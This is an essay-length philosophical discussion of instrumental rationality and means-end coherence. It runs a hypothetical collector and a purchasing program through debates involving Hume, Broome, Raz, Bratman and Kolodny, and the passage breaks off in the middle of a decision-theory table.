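# Instrumental Rationality and Reflective Endorsement: Can an Agent Be Rational About Goals It Has Never Endorsed?

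## What it means to call an agent rational about its means

On the usual definition, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. A smoker who decides to quit meets this standard if she stops buying cigarettes, but not if she does nothing about it. The definition leaves out where the ends came from, whether they are any good, and whether the agent would endorse them on reflection. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about how much that omission matters, and their disagreement bears on software built or trained to pursue an objective.

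In a hypothetical case, Mara goes to bed with no interest in old newspapers. Overnight, someone implants an aim in her by a method that bypasses her judgement, and she wakes determined to own every issue of a newspaper that closed decades ago. She finds out which libraries are selling their duplicates, learns to date loose pages by their advertisements, sets a ceiling on each bid and drops a dealer who sends her reprints. She has never asked herself whether the collection is worth having. A company gives a purchasing program the same objective, and the program searches catalogues, compares prices and places bids. Is Mara rational in what she does, and is the program rational in what it does?

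### Ends, means, desires and intentions

An end, or goal, is what an agent aims to do or bring about. A means is an action or intention that helps to bring the end about, and it can help in several ways. A winning bid causes Mara to own an issue. Buying the issue of 3 March is already part of owning the full set. Registering with the auction house only puts her in a position to bid, and keeping the paper dry prevents a loss that would undo her work. A means need only have some chance of helping, so a letter to a collector who almost never sells also counts.

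Desires and intentions are harder to distinguish, and the difference affects what counts as irrational. A desire inclines an agent towards something, while an intention commits the agent to doing it and guides planning. Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the traditional view takes our ends to be the objects of our desires, while many recent discussions focus on intentions. His example is someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. There is nothing wrong with having both desires, even though one will go unsatisfied. But it would be irrational to intend to work on the paper and take no steps towards doing so, or to intend both to work on the paper and to see the film. Similarly, Mara may want both to buy the newspapers and to keep her savings, but once she intends to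 complete the set, doing nothing towards it starts to seem irrational.

Intentions also differ from beliefs in what philosophers call "direction of fit". A belief should change when it turns out to be false. But as Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) point out in *Practical Reason*, a person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday has no such reason to revise her intention when she notices that she has not yet gone. Instead, she goes shopping and so makes the world match her intention. Mara clearly has states of both kinds. The program's skill at bidding does not settle whether it has them too, or has only an objective that its makers describe in those words.

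### Coherence and reasons

Calling an agent "rational" can mean that her attitudes and actions cohere with one another, or that she does what she has reason to do, where a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two senses with the case of a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and intends to do it. He knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for starting the war. If he forms that intention, his attitudes will cohere, but this leaves open whether he ought to form it.

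The answer depends on one's theory of reasons. On a value-based theory, the ends an agent has reason to pursue depend on what is valuable, not on what he wants, so presumably the madman ought not to press the button. On a desire-based theory, an agent has reason to do whatever would best satisfy his strongest present desires for things as ends, so its defenders must accept that the madman ought to press it. Even when the end is harmless and reasons depend only on desires, an agent can be coherent and still have no reason to act as she does. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin is coherent when she reaches for the tonic. But if reasons depend on her actual circumstances, she has no reason to drink what she mixes.

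Recent work calls coherence "structural rationality" and responding properly to reasons "substantive rationality". One mark of structural rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), is that an observer can assess it without knowing anything about the agent's situation. Suppose Mara intends to complete her set of old newspapers, believes that she must register today to do so, and does not intend to register. A devoted archivist and a person who thinks old newspapers are rubbish can agree that her attitudes are incoherent. To judge whether she has good reason to collect the papers, they would need to know what the papers are worth, what else she could do with the money, and what she knows about both.

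The distinction also matters in moral argument. In a 1983 book, Stephen Darwall discussed the inference from the irrationality of ignoring one's means to the conclusion that ends create reasons. In a version of his example, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is therefore irrational. If every irrationality were a failure to respond to reasons, her murderous intention would have given her a strong reason to use the cleaver. Darwall blocked the inference by treating her fault as incoherence, which implies nothing about what she has reason to do.

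Some philosophers deny that there are two kinds of rationality. John Broome reserves the word for coherence, partly because of cases like that of Lois, who doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The contamination is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but it would be odd to call her irrational for eating it. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it concerns only the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available to her. Other philosophers hold that the two notions amount to the same thing, or that incoherence is simply a sure sign that at least one attitude lacks adequate reasons. Some of this disagreement is about how to use the word "rationality", but the underlying distinction remains, because even Broome agrees that what one's reasons support is a separate question.

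Mara, as described, is coherent, but whether she has reason to pursue her new aim is harder to answer. If the aim is her strongest desire, a simple desire-based theory implies that she has reason to pursue it, however the desire arose. On a value-based theory, she has reason to pursue it only if there is something good about owning the newspapers, such as saving a record of a town that nobody else has kept. If there isn't, she is fully coherent in pursuing an end she has no reason to pursue.

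### Thin and thick conceptions

A thin conception of rationality requires only coherence. The social theorist Jon Elster adapted the label from John Rawls in *Rationality*, the opening chapter of his *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016). On Elster's thin theory, an agent's beliefs must be consistent with one another, as must her desires, and her action must be consistent with the beliefs and desires that are reasons for it. The theory sets no further requirements on those beliefs and desires.

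Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, warns against equating thin rationality with getting the most of what one wants. The two are easy to confuse because the standard illustration of thin rationality is the textbook consumer, who picks the best affordable basket of goods. Elster allows a weaker version, on which an action need only be a way of realising the desire, given the agent's beliefs. Mongin connects this version with Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or settling for an option that is good enough. So Mara is not irrational for taking a decent copy at a fair price when a longer search might have saved her a little money.

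Thick conceptions may also require that the ends be good, that reasons support them, that the agent endorse them on reflection, or that they formed in the right way. Elster's own "broad theory" is a thick conception. It requires that beliefs rest on the available evidence and that desires be autonomous, which is a condition on how they came about. He offered it as a middle position between requiring only that desires be consistent, which he thought too weak, and requiring that they be ethically good, which he thought too strong. Mara's case tests this middle position, since her aim need not be wicked or inconsistent, only odd in its history and in her never having considered it.

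### Hume, and why many read him as a sceptic

The most famous statement of the refusal to judge ends is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good.

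According to Hume, reason compares ideas, as in mathematics, and traces causes and effects, but neither activity moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and knowledge of causes does not move us unless we already care about the cause or the effect. Hume argued that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, so reason, which cannot produce impulses, cannot hold them back either. He also argued that a passion, his word for desires and emotions alike, does not represent anything. Being angry is a condition, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Contradicting reason means misrepresenting how things are, so a passion cannot contradict reason.

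Philosophers have long taken this as the founding statement of instrumentalism, the view that reason's only practical role is to find means to ends it does not choose. Millgram (1995) observes in *Was Hume a Humean?* that "Humean" had become a synonym for "instrumentalist" in discussions of practical reasoning. Hume's text supports this reading less than it first appears to. He allows that we may call a passion unreasonable when we choose means insufficient for our end, but within a few lines he says that, strictly speaking, only the false judgement about causes and effects is unreasonable, never the passion.

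That correction creates problems for the instrumentalist reading. Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who wants to live, knows that the window is the only way out, and sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. The man has made no mistake about causes and effects, so on Hume's account nothing about him is contrary to reason, yet he is clearly instrumentally irrational. The account also finds fault with agents who are not instrumentally irrational. A driver who intends to reach Memphis and takes the wrong motorway because she believes it is the right one has a false belief, but her attitudes are coherent. For such reasons, Jean Hampton, Millgram and Christine Korsgaard read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. On their reading, he recognised standards for belief but none for intention or action, not even a requirement to take the means to one's ends.

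Kieran Setiya has objected to the sceptical reading, and *Hume and practical reason* (Kong, 2013) defends a non-sceptical one, partly on the ground that scepticism would leave Hume unable to justify parts of his political thought. But the wording of this section of the *Treatise* favours the sceptical reading. When Hume describes people who discover that their means will not work, he says that their passions yield at once, which is a claim about how people behave, not about what they are required to do. He does write that reason "ought only to be the slave of the passions", but that "ought" concerns reason's role, not what the man on the windowsill should do.

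The thin conception therefore follows Hume in not judging ends, but its demand that means fit ends needs another source. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that the instrumental principle is itself an objective norm, since if it binds us at all, it binds us whether or not we want to comply. Someone who declines to criticise Mara's end because there are no objective norms must explain why the norm about means is an exception.

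### Part, whole, or enough

Writers on this subject often slide between three claims about instrumental rationality:

- It is part of rationality.
- It is the whole of practical rationality, meaning rationality in decision and action.
- It is enough to make something a rational agent.

Almost everyone accepts that instrumental rationality is part of rationality. The few who disagree, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, deny that coherence is a requirement in its own right. They do not think it is fine to ignore the means to one's ends, but they explain the apparent fault by the reasons that apply to the agent.

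The claim that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality is far more contentious. If it is true, acting morally is rational only when it serves one's ends, and sometimes it may not. Way distinguishes two theses here. The first is that the principles of instrumental rationality are the only principles of practical rationality. The second is that what one has reason to do depends on one's desires. One can hold the second without the first, because a theory that bases reasons on desires can still allow reasons for ends: wanting pleasure may give a person reason to want friendship for its own sake. Requirements of coherence also pose a problem for the first thesis. It is incoherent to intend two things that one believes cannot both be done, and it seems incoherent to refuse to intend what one believes one ought to do. Neither fault is simply a failure to take the means to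 an end.

James Dreier argues that instrumental rationality is special by comparing it to a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Adding another premise does not help, because the tortoise still will not draw the conclusion. Similarly, if an agent never moves from ends to means, giving her the further end of being instrumentally rational would not help, because she would not take the means to that end either. Dreier concludes that an agent must accept instrumental rationality before she can have any reasons, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the second conclusion does not follow from the first, since a disposition may be necessary for having reasons without determining what those reasons are.

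The claim that instrumental rationality is enough for rational agency has the same gap. Korsgaard argues that if timidity, idleness or depression always stopped a person from pursuing an end, that person would never really will one, and so would not exist as an agent. If she is right, an agent needs some instrumental rationality, but it does not follow that anything that reliably takes the means to a target is a rational agent.

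The claims are independent in other ways too. Someone could hold that instrumental rationality makes Mara a rational agent and still fault her end. Someone could also hold that practical rationality is just the fit of means to ends, but that only creatures with beliefs and intentions are candidates for it. Mara is a candidate on any view, so the main question in her case is whether practical rationality involves anything more than that fit. The program's bids may suit its objective as well as Mara's suit hers, but it can't have coherent attitudes unless it has attitudes in the first place.

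## The requirement of means-end coherence

An auction house is about to sell what Mara believes is the last surviving copy of one issue of her newspaper. She intends to complete her set, and she believes she will do so only if she now intends to bid. The sale starts in a few minutes, and she does not intend to bid. Philosophers call her condition means-end incoherence. In general terms, an agent is means-end incoherent if all of the following hold at the same time:

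- She intends to do E.
- She believes that she will do E only if she now intends to do M.
- She does not intend to do M.

Most philosophers agree that such an agent violates some requirement, but they disagree about exactly what the requirement demands and whether anyone has a reason to comply with it.

### Why the definition has these clauses

The definition covers only means that the agent believes to be necessary. Someone who intends to go to Alaska may believe that a flight would get him there but not intend to fly, because he would rather take a cheaper ship. His attitudes would be incoherent only if he believed that flying was the only way to get there.

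The agent must also believe that *intending* M is necessary, not just that M itself is. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may know that she cannot do it without causing pain, but she need not intend the pain, since it will come anyway. She does need to intend to use her instruments, because she won't use them otherwise. Broome (2005) makes the same point in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* with the Queen, who intends to catch a plane at ten and believes that she must be awake at six to do so. If she is getting up at five to feed the corgis, she can be rational without intending to be awake at six.

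The word "now" is included because some means can wait. A new doctoral student may believe that she will eventually have to intend to submit the final paperwork, but not intend to yet, because she trusts herself to form the intention when the time comes. Revising one's attitudes also takes time. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero suggests a "grace period" for this, though he doubts that anyone could say exactly how long it should last. With these allowances, real opportunities for incoherence may be rare, as Raz has noted. Mara's case is one of them because the sale is about to start and she has had all morning to think about it.

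The requirement depends on what the agent believes about the means, whether or not the belief is true. If a second copy of the issue is in an attic somewhere, Mara's belief is false, but her attitudes still clash. Beliefs can also fall short of certainty, which makes some cases hard to classify. Suppose a man intends to arrive on time, believes he will manage it only by stealing his neighbour's car, and is unwilling to steal it, but thinks there is a very small chance he could get there by bicycle. Some philosophers think he may rationally keep his intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead that he may rationally aim to arrive on time but should not, strictly speaking, intend it. If so, a person can have an end in a loose sense without being subject to the full requirement.

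Broome's man on the windowsill of the burning hotel meets all the conditions without any false belief, so telling him more about the fire or the exit would not help. Rage, depression, distraction and grief can stop people from taking a step they know is necessary.

Sergio Tenenbaum has proposed a broader theory, on which instrumental rationality is a relation between intentional actions and covers sufficient and merely helpful means as well as necessary ones. Brunero objects with the example of a swimmer who has decided to enter tomorrow's race and knows that online registration is about to close, yet does not intend to register. She is already irrational, but it seems wrong to say that she is already pursuing anything, since she has not packed her kit or looked up the route. Tenenbaum can answer that pursuits have gaps. A baker who goes to check on the cat is still baking a cake, and perhaps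 the swimmer's pursuit begins with a gap. But if she never takes a step towards the race, there is no pursuit for the gap to belong to. Brunero's objection is a good reason to keep intentions in the definition. It also makes the purchasing program harder to assess, since its observable bids do not show whether it intended anything before it made them.

### Narrow and wide scope

The requirement that Mara violates can be read in two ways:

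- **Narrow scope:** If an agent intends E and believes that she will do E only if she now intends M, then rationality requires her to intend M.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires of an agent that, if she intends E and believes that she will do E only if she now intends M, then she intends M.

On the narrow reading, Mara's end and her belief trigger a demand for one particular attitude, the intention to bid. On the wide reading, the demand is on the whole combination, and she has three ways to meet it:

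- She can form the intention to bid.
- She can give up the aim of completing the set.
- She can stop believing that she will complete the set only if she now intends to bid, for instance because a librarian tells her about another copy.

The main objection to the narrow reading relies on the premise that agents ought to do what rationality requires of them. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing, so he ought to intend it. Philosophers call this step "detachment", because it separates a conclusion about the means from the conditional that it came from. They call the result "bootstrapping", because the ruler would acquire an obligation to intend the killing just by intending to stay in power.

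The wide reading, by contrast, implies at most that the ruler ought to avoid the combination, which he can do by giving up his ambition. Broome compares detachment to a well-known fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Ann is a widow, she has been married. Ann is a widow. It does not follow that she has necessarily been married, since she could have stayed single. Similarly, a requirement to intend M if one intends E does not imply, when one intends E, a requirement to intend M.

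Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that the wide reading still faces the problem if the requirement also gives us reasons. Suppose the ruler has a reason to avoid the incoherent combination and his belief about his rival stays fixed. He can conform to that reason either by giving up his ambition or by intending to kill. According to Raz, we have reason to do whatever would bring us into conformity with a reason, so the ruler has a reason to intend the killing. Other reasons may outweigh it, but he still has it because of his ambition. Raz concludes that there is no general reason to be coherent.

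Broome replies with the case of someone who has a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of him would prevent the hunger, and so would killing himself, but Broome denies that this person has any reason to kill himself. If that is right, a reason to do one of two things need not be a reason to do each of them. Raz is willing to say that there is such a reason, and that it sounds absurd only because the reasons against suicide are so much stronger. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* points out that a defender of the wide reading can say the same about the ruler. On that view, the ruler has a reason to intend the killing, but one too weak by comparison to be worth mentioning. So Raz's defence of his principle about reasons weakens the argument he wanted to base on it.

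Another objection to the wide reading, the symmetry objection, does not depend on whether rationality gives us reasons. The wide reading treats all three ways of resolving the incoherence as equally good, but they do not seem equally rational. If Mara stops believing that the auction matters just because bidding would be a nuisance, she satisfies the requirement through wishful thinking. And if she drops her aim, she seems to have escaped the requirement more than complied with it.

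The complaint about belief is easier to answer. Rationality also has requirements on belief, and one of those can explain why Mara should not change her mind without evidence, so the wide-scope requirement does not have to explain every fault by itself. The complaint about dropping the end is harder to assess, because the narrow reading has a natural account of it, on which an agent who drops the end is no longer required to take the means. But someone who gives up an ambition when she sees what she would have to sacrifice for it seems to have responded rationally to a conflict in her attitudes, and the wide reading explains why giving it up counts as resolving that conflict.

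### Ends that an agent cannot drop

The advantage of the wide reading is that there is always another way to be coherent, but some agents may not have one. Suppose that whoever implanted Mara's aim also made her unable to lose it, and that the evidence about the last copy is so strong that she cannot doubt it either. Only one of her three ways out remains. The following argument then seems to show that she ought to take it:

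1. Mara ought to avoid the incoherent combination.
2. Because she cannot change her end or her belief, intending to bid is a necessary means to avoiding it.
3. If one ought to do something, one ought to take any necessary means to doing it.
4. Therefore, Mara ought to intend to bid.

This conclusion may seem harmless when the end is a set of newspapers, but the same argument shows that the ruler ought to intend murder if he cannot shed his ambition or his belief about his rival. Kieran Setiya, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan, has used cases like this to show that the wide reading does not always prevent bootstrapping. The argument also works with "has a reason to" in place of "ought to", in which case the conclusion is that the ruler has at least some reason to intend to kill his rival.

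Some philosophers reply by rejecting step 3. In a case due to Jackson and Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he cannot review it unless he accepts the commission. But he would almost certainly never write the review if he accepted, so perhaps he ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that this gives Procrastinate duties he cannot fulfil together, since he ought to accept and write the review but also ought to decline. Even if the case refutes step 3 as stated, it may not help with the ruler, because accepting the commission is unlikely to produce a review, whereas forming the murderous intention would certainly make the ruler coherent. A revised principle that dealt with Procrastinate could still imply that the ruler ought to form that intention.

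A more promising reply is to question step 1. Suppose that the only way to improve a college's policy is to kill an old don who vetoes every change. It doesn't seem to follow that anyone ought to kill the don. The need to kill him is a strong reason against improving the policy, so it is no longer true that one ought to improve it. Similarly, if the ruler can become coherent only by intending murder, then perhaps he ought to stay incoherent. This reply gives up the idea that one always ought to be coherent, but for a reason that is easy to understand.

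Michael Bratman also rejects step 1, on different grounds. He thinks we have a reason to be coherent because we have a reason to govern our own lives, and coherence is part of doing so. If Mara can no longer revise an end, she can no longer govern herself with respect to it. She then has no reason to be coherent about it, and so no such reason can carry over to the means. Bratman accepts that the rational requirement remains, so an agent in this position can be irrational without having a reason to change.

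Brunero objects that an agent may not know that her end is fixed. Mara could think carefully about her newspapers, consider giving them up, and decide to bid, without learning that she could not have given up the end. If this is self-government, as it seems to be, then on Bratman's view she has a reason to be coherent after all, and that reason carries over to the means. A ruler who didn't know that his ambition was fixed would then have a reason to intend murder. To avoid this, Bratman would have to say that someone can fail to govern herself even though she deliberates well and notices nothing wrong.

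Raz's view is the simplest way to avoid this problem. If coherence never gives us reasons of its own, it can't give a murderer a reason to kill, whether or not he could have had a different end. But anyone who holds this view still has to explain what is wrong with the man on the windowsill.

### What makes incoherence a fault

A good explanation of the requirement has to account for why an incoherent agent has gone wrong in some way even if her end is worthless, and why she puts something right by becoming coherent, whichever way she does it.

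Broome treats rationality as a source of requirements, like the law, grammar or convention. Convention requires people to shake hands with the right hand, so someone who offers the left is incorrect by that standard, but this doesn't settle whether he has any reason to offer the right. Broome thinks it is also an open question whether we have any reason to do what rationality requires. He used to write that we "ought" to intend the necessary means to our ends, but later called this careless because it implied that we have a reason to. In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) reports finding no satisfactory argument that we do.

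According to *Vindicating the normativity of rationality*, the search for an independent justification repeats the mistake that H. A. Prichard saw in asking "why be moral?", and the failure to find one should not shake our confidence in rational requirements. By contrast, Kiesewetter finds it obscure what a rational requirement could be if we need have no reason to comply with it, as reported in *The Normativity of Rationality*, a review of his book of the same name. Broome can respond by pointing to grammar and convention, but this comparison does not explain why most people think the man on the windowsill makes a more serious kind of mistake than someone who offers the wrong hand.

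Kiesewetter himself explains the fault in terms of reasons: attitudes are incoherent when they guarantee that the agent has failed somewhere to respond properly to her reasons. If Mara's reasons support completing the set and believing that this depends on her intending to bid, they presumably support bidding too. The usual counterexample involves an end that is merely permissible. Suppose a woman's reasons allow her to go to the supermarket but do not require it, and her evidence shows that she can get there only by bicycle. Considered separately, intending to go and not intending to cycle are both permissible, so it is hard to see which goes against her reasons. One could say that her intention to go makes her reasons favour cycling, but this brings back the idea that we can create reasons by forming intentions.

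Bratman thinks the combination of attitudes itself prevents self-government, so no single attitude needs to be at fault. Borrowing an idea from Harry Frankfurt, he says that an agent governs her own life only if there is a fact about where she stands. If Mara intends to complete the set but will not intend what she thinks it takes, on Bratman's view there is no fact about where she stands on the newspapers. This gives her a reason to be coherent on each occasion. The more obvious argument, that a general habit of coherence is useful, lacks this advantage, since a reason to have a habit is not always a reason to exercise it.

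In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero argues that this account generates too few reasons and too many. Some incoherent people do have a place where they stand, so Bratman's account gives them no reason to change. Other people lack such a place without being irrational. Brunero's example is Sally, who is torn between an academic career in philosophy, which she would find fulfilling, and a job in Silicon Valley, which would let her give much more to charity. She has good reasons for both attitudes and need not be incoherent, yet Bratman's account implies that she has a weighty reason to stop being ambivalent. Niko Kolodny doubts whether this kind of inner order, which he calls "psychic tidiness", matters for its own sake, and thinks it outlandish to list it alongside friendship, pleasure and knowledge.

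Jonathan Way's more modest explanation is that intending an end without intending the means wastes effort. Mara is disposed to keep checking her progress and looking for ways to complete a set that, given what she believes, she won't complete. This gives her a reason to change, but other reasons can outweigh a little wasted attention, and she would still be incoherent if they did. So Way has found something bad about incoherence, but it doesn't explain why the requirement seems strict.

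### The cognitivist explanation

Cognitivists try to avoid these problems by explaining practical incoherence as a fault in belief. In its strong form, cognitivism holds that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Since Mara intends to complete the set, she believes that she will. She also believes that she will complete it only if she intends to bid. Rationality requires people to believe what follows this directly from their beliefs, so she must either believe that she intends to bid or give up one of the other two beliefs. She is no longer incoherent if she gives up the belief connecting the set to the bid, or if she gives up the belief that she will complete the set, since on this view she then no longer intends to complete it.

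The difficulty is with the remaining option, that Mara believes she intends to bid when she does not. Her beliefs would then be consistent, but she would still be means-end incoherent because she would lack the intention. A cognitivist could say that believing one has an intention is enough to have it, but people can be wrong about their other attitudes, and it is unclear why intentions should be an exception. The cognitivist could instead say that false beliefs about one's own intentions are always irrational. But a false belief is not usually incoherent, so this exception also needs an explanation.

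People also seem able to intend something without believing that they will succeed. Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to go on "autopilot" while riding. He may have no belief about whether he will stop. Yet if he believes that to stop there he must intend to turn off at the bridge, and he doesn't intend to, he is incoherent in the same way as Mara. Strong cognitivism cannot explain this incoherence, because it relies on a belief that he doesn't have.

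A weaker version is only that an agent who intends to do something does not believe she will fail. This accommodates the cyclist, but it makes giving up the end look more rational than it should. If Mara is aware that she does not intend to bid, she has good evidence that she won't complete the set. Reasoning normally from that evidence, she should conclude that she will fail and so lose her end. But it would be at least as rational for her to bid, because evidence about what one will do cannot settle the question while one can still decide to do something else.

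### Doing without instrumental rationality

Raz agrees that incoherent people are irrational, but denies that their irrationality is a special, instrumental kind. He describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she cannot buy it without making an offer, and says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whatever the merits of the car. Raz thinks her capacity to respond to what she regards as reasons has malfunctioned, at least on this occasion. The same capacity can fail in other ways, such as dithering, constantly changing one's mind, or sticking to a conclusion that one ought to re-examine.

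An agent can also fail before there is any question of means. Raz compares a teacher who believes he ought to care about how well he teaches, but doesn't, with one who does care but fails to write the detailed comments he thinks good teaching requires. Both show the same weakness, but only the second fails to take a means. Wallace's reply, *Comment on Raz* (2005), describes the general dispositions Raz has in mind as "virtues of agency", which tend to make us better at achieving what we set out to do. They are valuable because of what they usually achieve, and it doesn't follow that exercising them is valuable every time. For example, a murderer who fails to buy the poison he needs has malfunctioned, even though everyone has reason to be glad that he failed.

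This is an attractive account of how someone with a terrible end can be irrational in failing to pursue it, but two points count against treating it as a complete theory. First, Broome observes that Raz still accepts that rationality requires people to intend the means they believe necessary, and if that is a requirement, it is fair to call it an instrumental one. So Raz has not shown that the requirement is a myth, although he may have shown that it has no special source. Second, requirements of rationality seem to call for a response. Telling Mara that her attitudes don't fit together puts pressure on her to change her mind about something, whereas telling someone that his eyes are bad does not, even though poor eyesight is also a malfunction.

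Kolodny tries to explain this pressure without assuming that coherence gives us any reasons. On his "transparency account", an agent who notices that she is incoherent can tell that one of her attitudes should change, and she ought then to form a view about which one. Once she has a view, rationality requires her to follow it, and to her this feels like responding to a reason. When we point out the conflict, we only direct her to what she already thinks she should do, or would think if she considered it. If she is wrong, the reason is only apparent. *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* argues that this account fails to explain why rationality seems to give us reasons.

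Kolodny's account also does not seem to handle the following case. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and believes she must poison the office coffee to do it. She knows she should give up the plan, but instead she forms the intention to poison the coffee. She has gone against both her judgement and her reasons, yet she has become more coherent in one respect, because she now intends the means she thought necessary. Kolodny's account can't explain that improvement, because it explains what she gets right by her following her own judgement, and she didn't follow it. The example suggests that means-end coherence does not depend on whether the agent approves of the end.

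Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, goes further than Raz, arguing that we can do without instrumental rationality altogether. He takes "instrumental" in its ordinary sense, in which an agent reasons instrumentally only if she intends to use something as a means of bringing about an end she wants to promote. Pursuing disarmament to produce peace is a clear case. He thinks much of what philosophers call instrumental reasoning is different. When someone knocks before entering a friend's room, knocking is what respecting the friend's privacy amounts to at that moment, not a means of producing a state of affairs in which people respect privacy. Similarly, someone may treasure a scarf as a token of friendship without using it to get anything.

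Sylvan replaces the relation between means and ends with the relation between actions and the values people act for. Unlike Kolodny, he still thinks rationality has a structure that we cannot reduce to apparent reasons. His account works best for people who see some value in what they are doing. It's less clear how it would apply to Mara, who has never considered what her newspapers are worth, or to a program that may not value anything.

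Sylvan's examples show that philosophers have used "means" loosely, but the requirement of coherence can be stated without the word. Broome notes that once his formula includes the condition that M will happen only if the agent intends it, he no longer needs to add that M is a means to E. Someone who intends to respect a friend's privacy and believes that this now depends on intending to knock, but does not intend to knock, is just as incoherent as Mara, whether or not knocking is a means to anything. Sylvan's proposal therefore bears more on why people's intentions are rational than on whether this combination is a fault.

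### Why coherence cannot be one more end

If coherence is a matter of functioning well, as Raz thinks, it is something an agent does with her ends. Lewis Carroll's puzzle about the tortoise supports this idea, because the tortoise lacks the habit of drawing conclusions and no extra premise can supply it.

Mara's problem at the auction has the same form. Suppose she acquires a second end, to do whatever means-end coherence requires. She believes that she will achieve this end, too, only if she either intends to bid or gives up on getting the set. If she does not move from ends to means, she now has two ends and still isn't bidding. She needs a disposition to form the intention to bid or revise another attitude when her attitudes conflict. Likewise, adding "pursue this objective effectively" to the purchasing program's objective would achieve nothing unless the program already chose its actions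 based on its objective.

Peter Railton uses the puzzle against someone who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. He argues that by asking whether compliance would serve her ends, she shows that she is already committed to instrumental rationality. She cannot treat that commitment as just another end to drop when she likes, because then it would not connect her other ends to her actions. But she could accept all this, regard instrumental rationality as a capacity she has, and still ask why she should exercise it on this occasion. She cannot answer that question just by pointing out that she has the capacity. Railton's argument therefore helps to show what sort of thing coherence is, but it does not show that anyone always has a reason to be coherent.

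The parallel with belief also counts against Dreier's stronger conclusion that all ultimate reasons are instrumental. Even if responding to arguments requires a disposition to draw simple logical conclusions, it doesn't follow that all reasons for belief depend on that disposition. Wet streets can be a reason to believe it has rained, and they don't obviously stop being one when the person looking at them reasons badly.

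An example from Raz raises the same doubt about action. Annabel has a two-year-old child and cares about nothing but her career. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, although she will do it if the crying disturbs her. Raz finds it difficult to deny that she has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food. Her reason to buy food is instrumental, but it comes from the child's need and not from any end of hers. Dreier could deny that she has this reason, but Carroll's puzzle would not support him, because Annabel is capable of taking the means to her ends. He would need a separate argument that her reasons depend on what she wants.

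## Coherent preferences, and which systems have goals

Means-end coherence covers cases in which an agent believes that a particular step is necessary for her goal. Most of Mara's choices involve no such step. Several auction houses are selling old newspapers, so she doesn't have to go to any one of them, and she can't be sure what she will win. Decision theory extends the thin conception of rationality to such choices by setting conditions on how an agent's preferences among uncertain prospects fit together.

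*Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), a chapter by Broome, relates this project to Hume. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean thinks that some combinations are irrational, though no single preference is. Suppose Mara would rather own the March issues than the April ones. She knows that the morning sale will get her March and the afternoon sale April, and she doesn't otherwise care which she attends. It is then irrational for her to prefer the afternoon sale. Moderate Humeans also object to inconsistent preferences, and they generally take the axioms of decision theory to describe what consistency requires.

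### The axioms and the representation theorem

Decision theorists treat an uncertain prospect as a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the best-known version of the theory in the 1940s. In one standard formulation it has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
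- **Transitivity:** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z. The same holds for indifference.
- **Independence:** If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a given chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- **Continuity:** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some chance of X (and otherwise Z) that she finds exactly as good as Y for certain.

Some of these look more like requirements of coherence than others. Mara may be unable to rank a rare issue with torn pages against a common one in perfect condition. She isn't indifferent, because adding a pound to one side doesn't settle the matter, as it would if she valued the two equally. This violates completeness, but it's hard to see what is incoherent about it. Independence is also easy to violate. If Mara prefers five issues for certain to a 0.6 chance of ten, independence requires her to prefer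 a 0.5 chance of five to a 0.3 chance of ten, since the new choice only halves both chances. But someone who values certainty might reasonably take the certain five in the first choice and the 0.3 chance of ten in the second, where neither option is certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if one can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the agent's preferences fix everything else.

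For example, suppose auction A gives Mara a 0.6 chance of ten missing issues and otherwise none, while auction B gives her five for certain. Which auction she should choose depends on her utility function:

| Utility function | Auction A | Auction B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of issues owned | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 5 | A |
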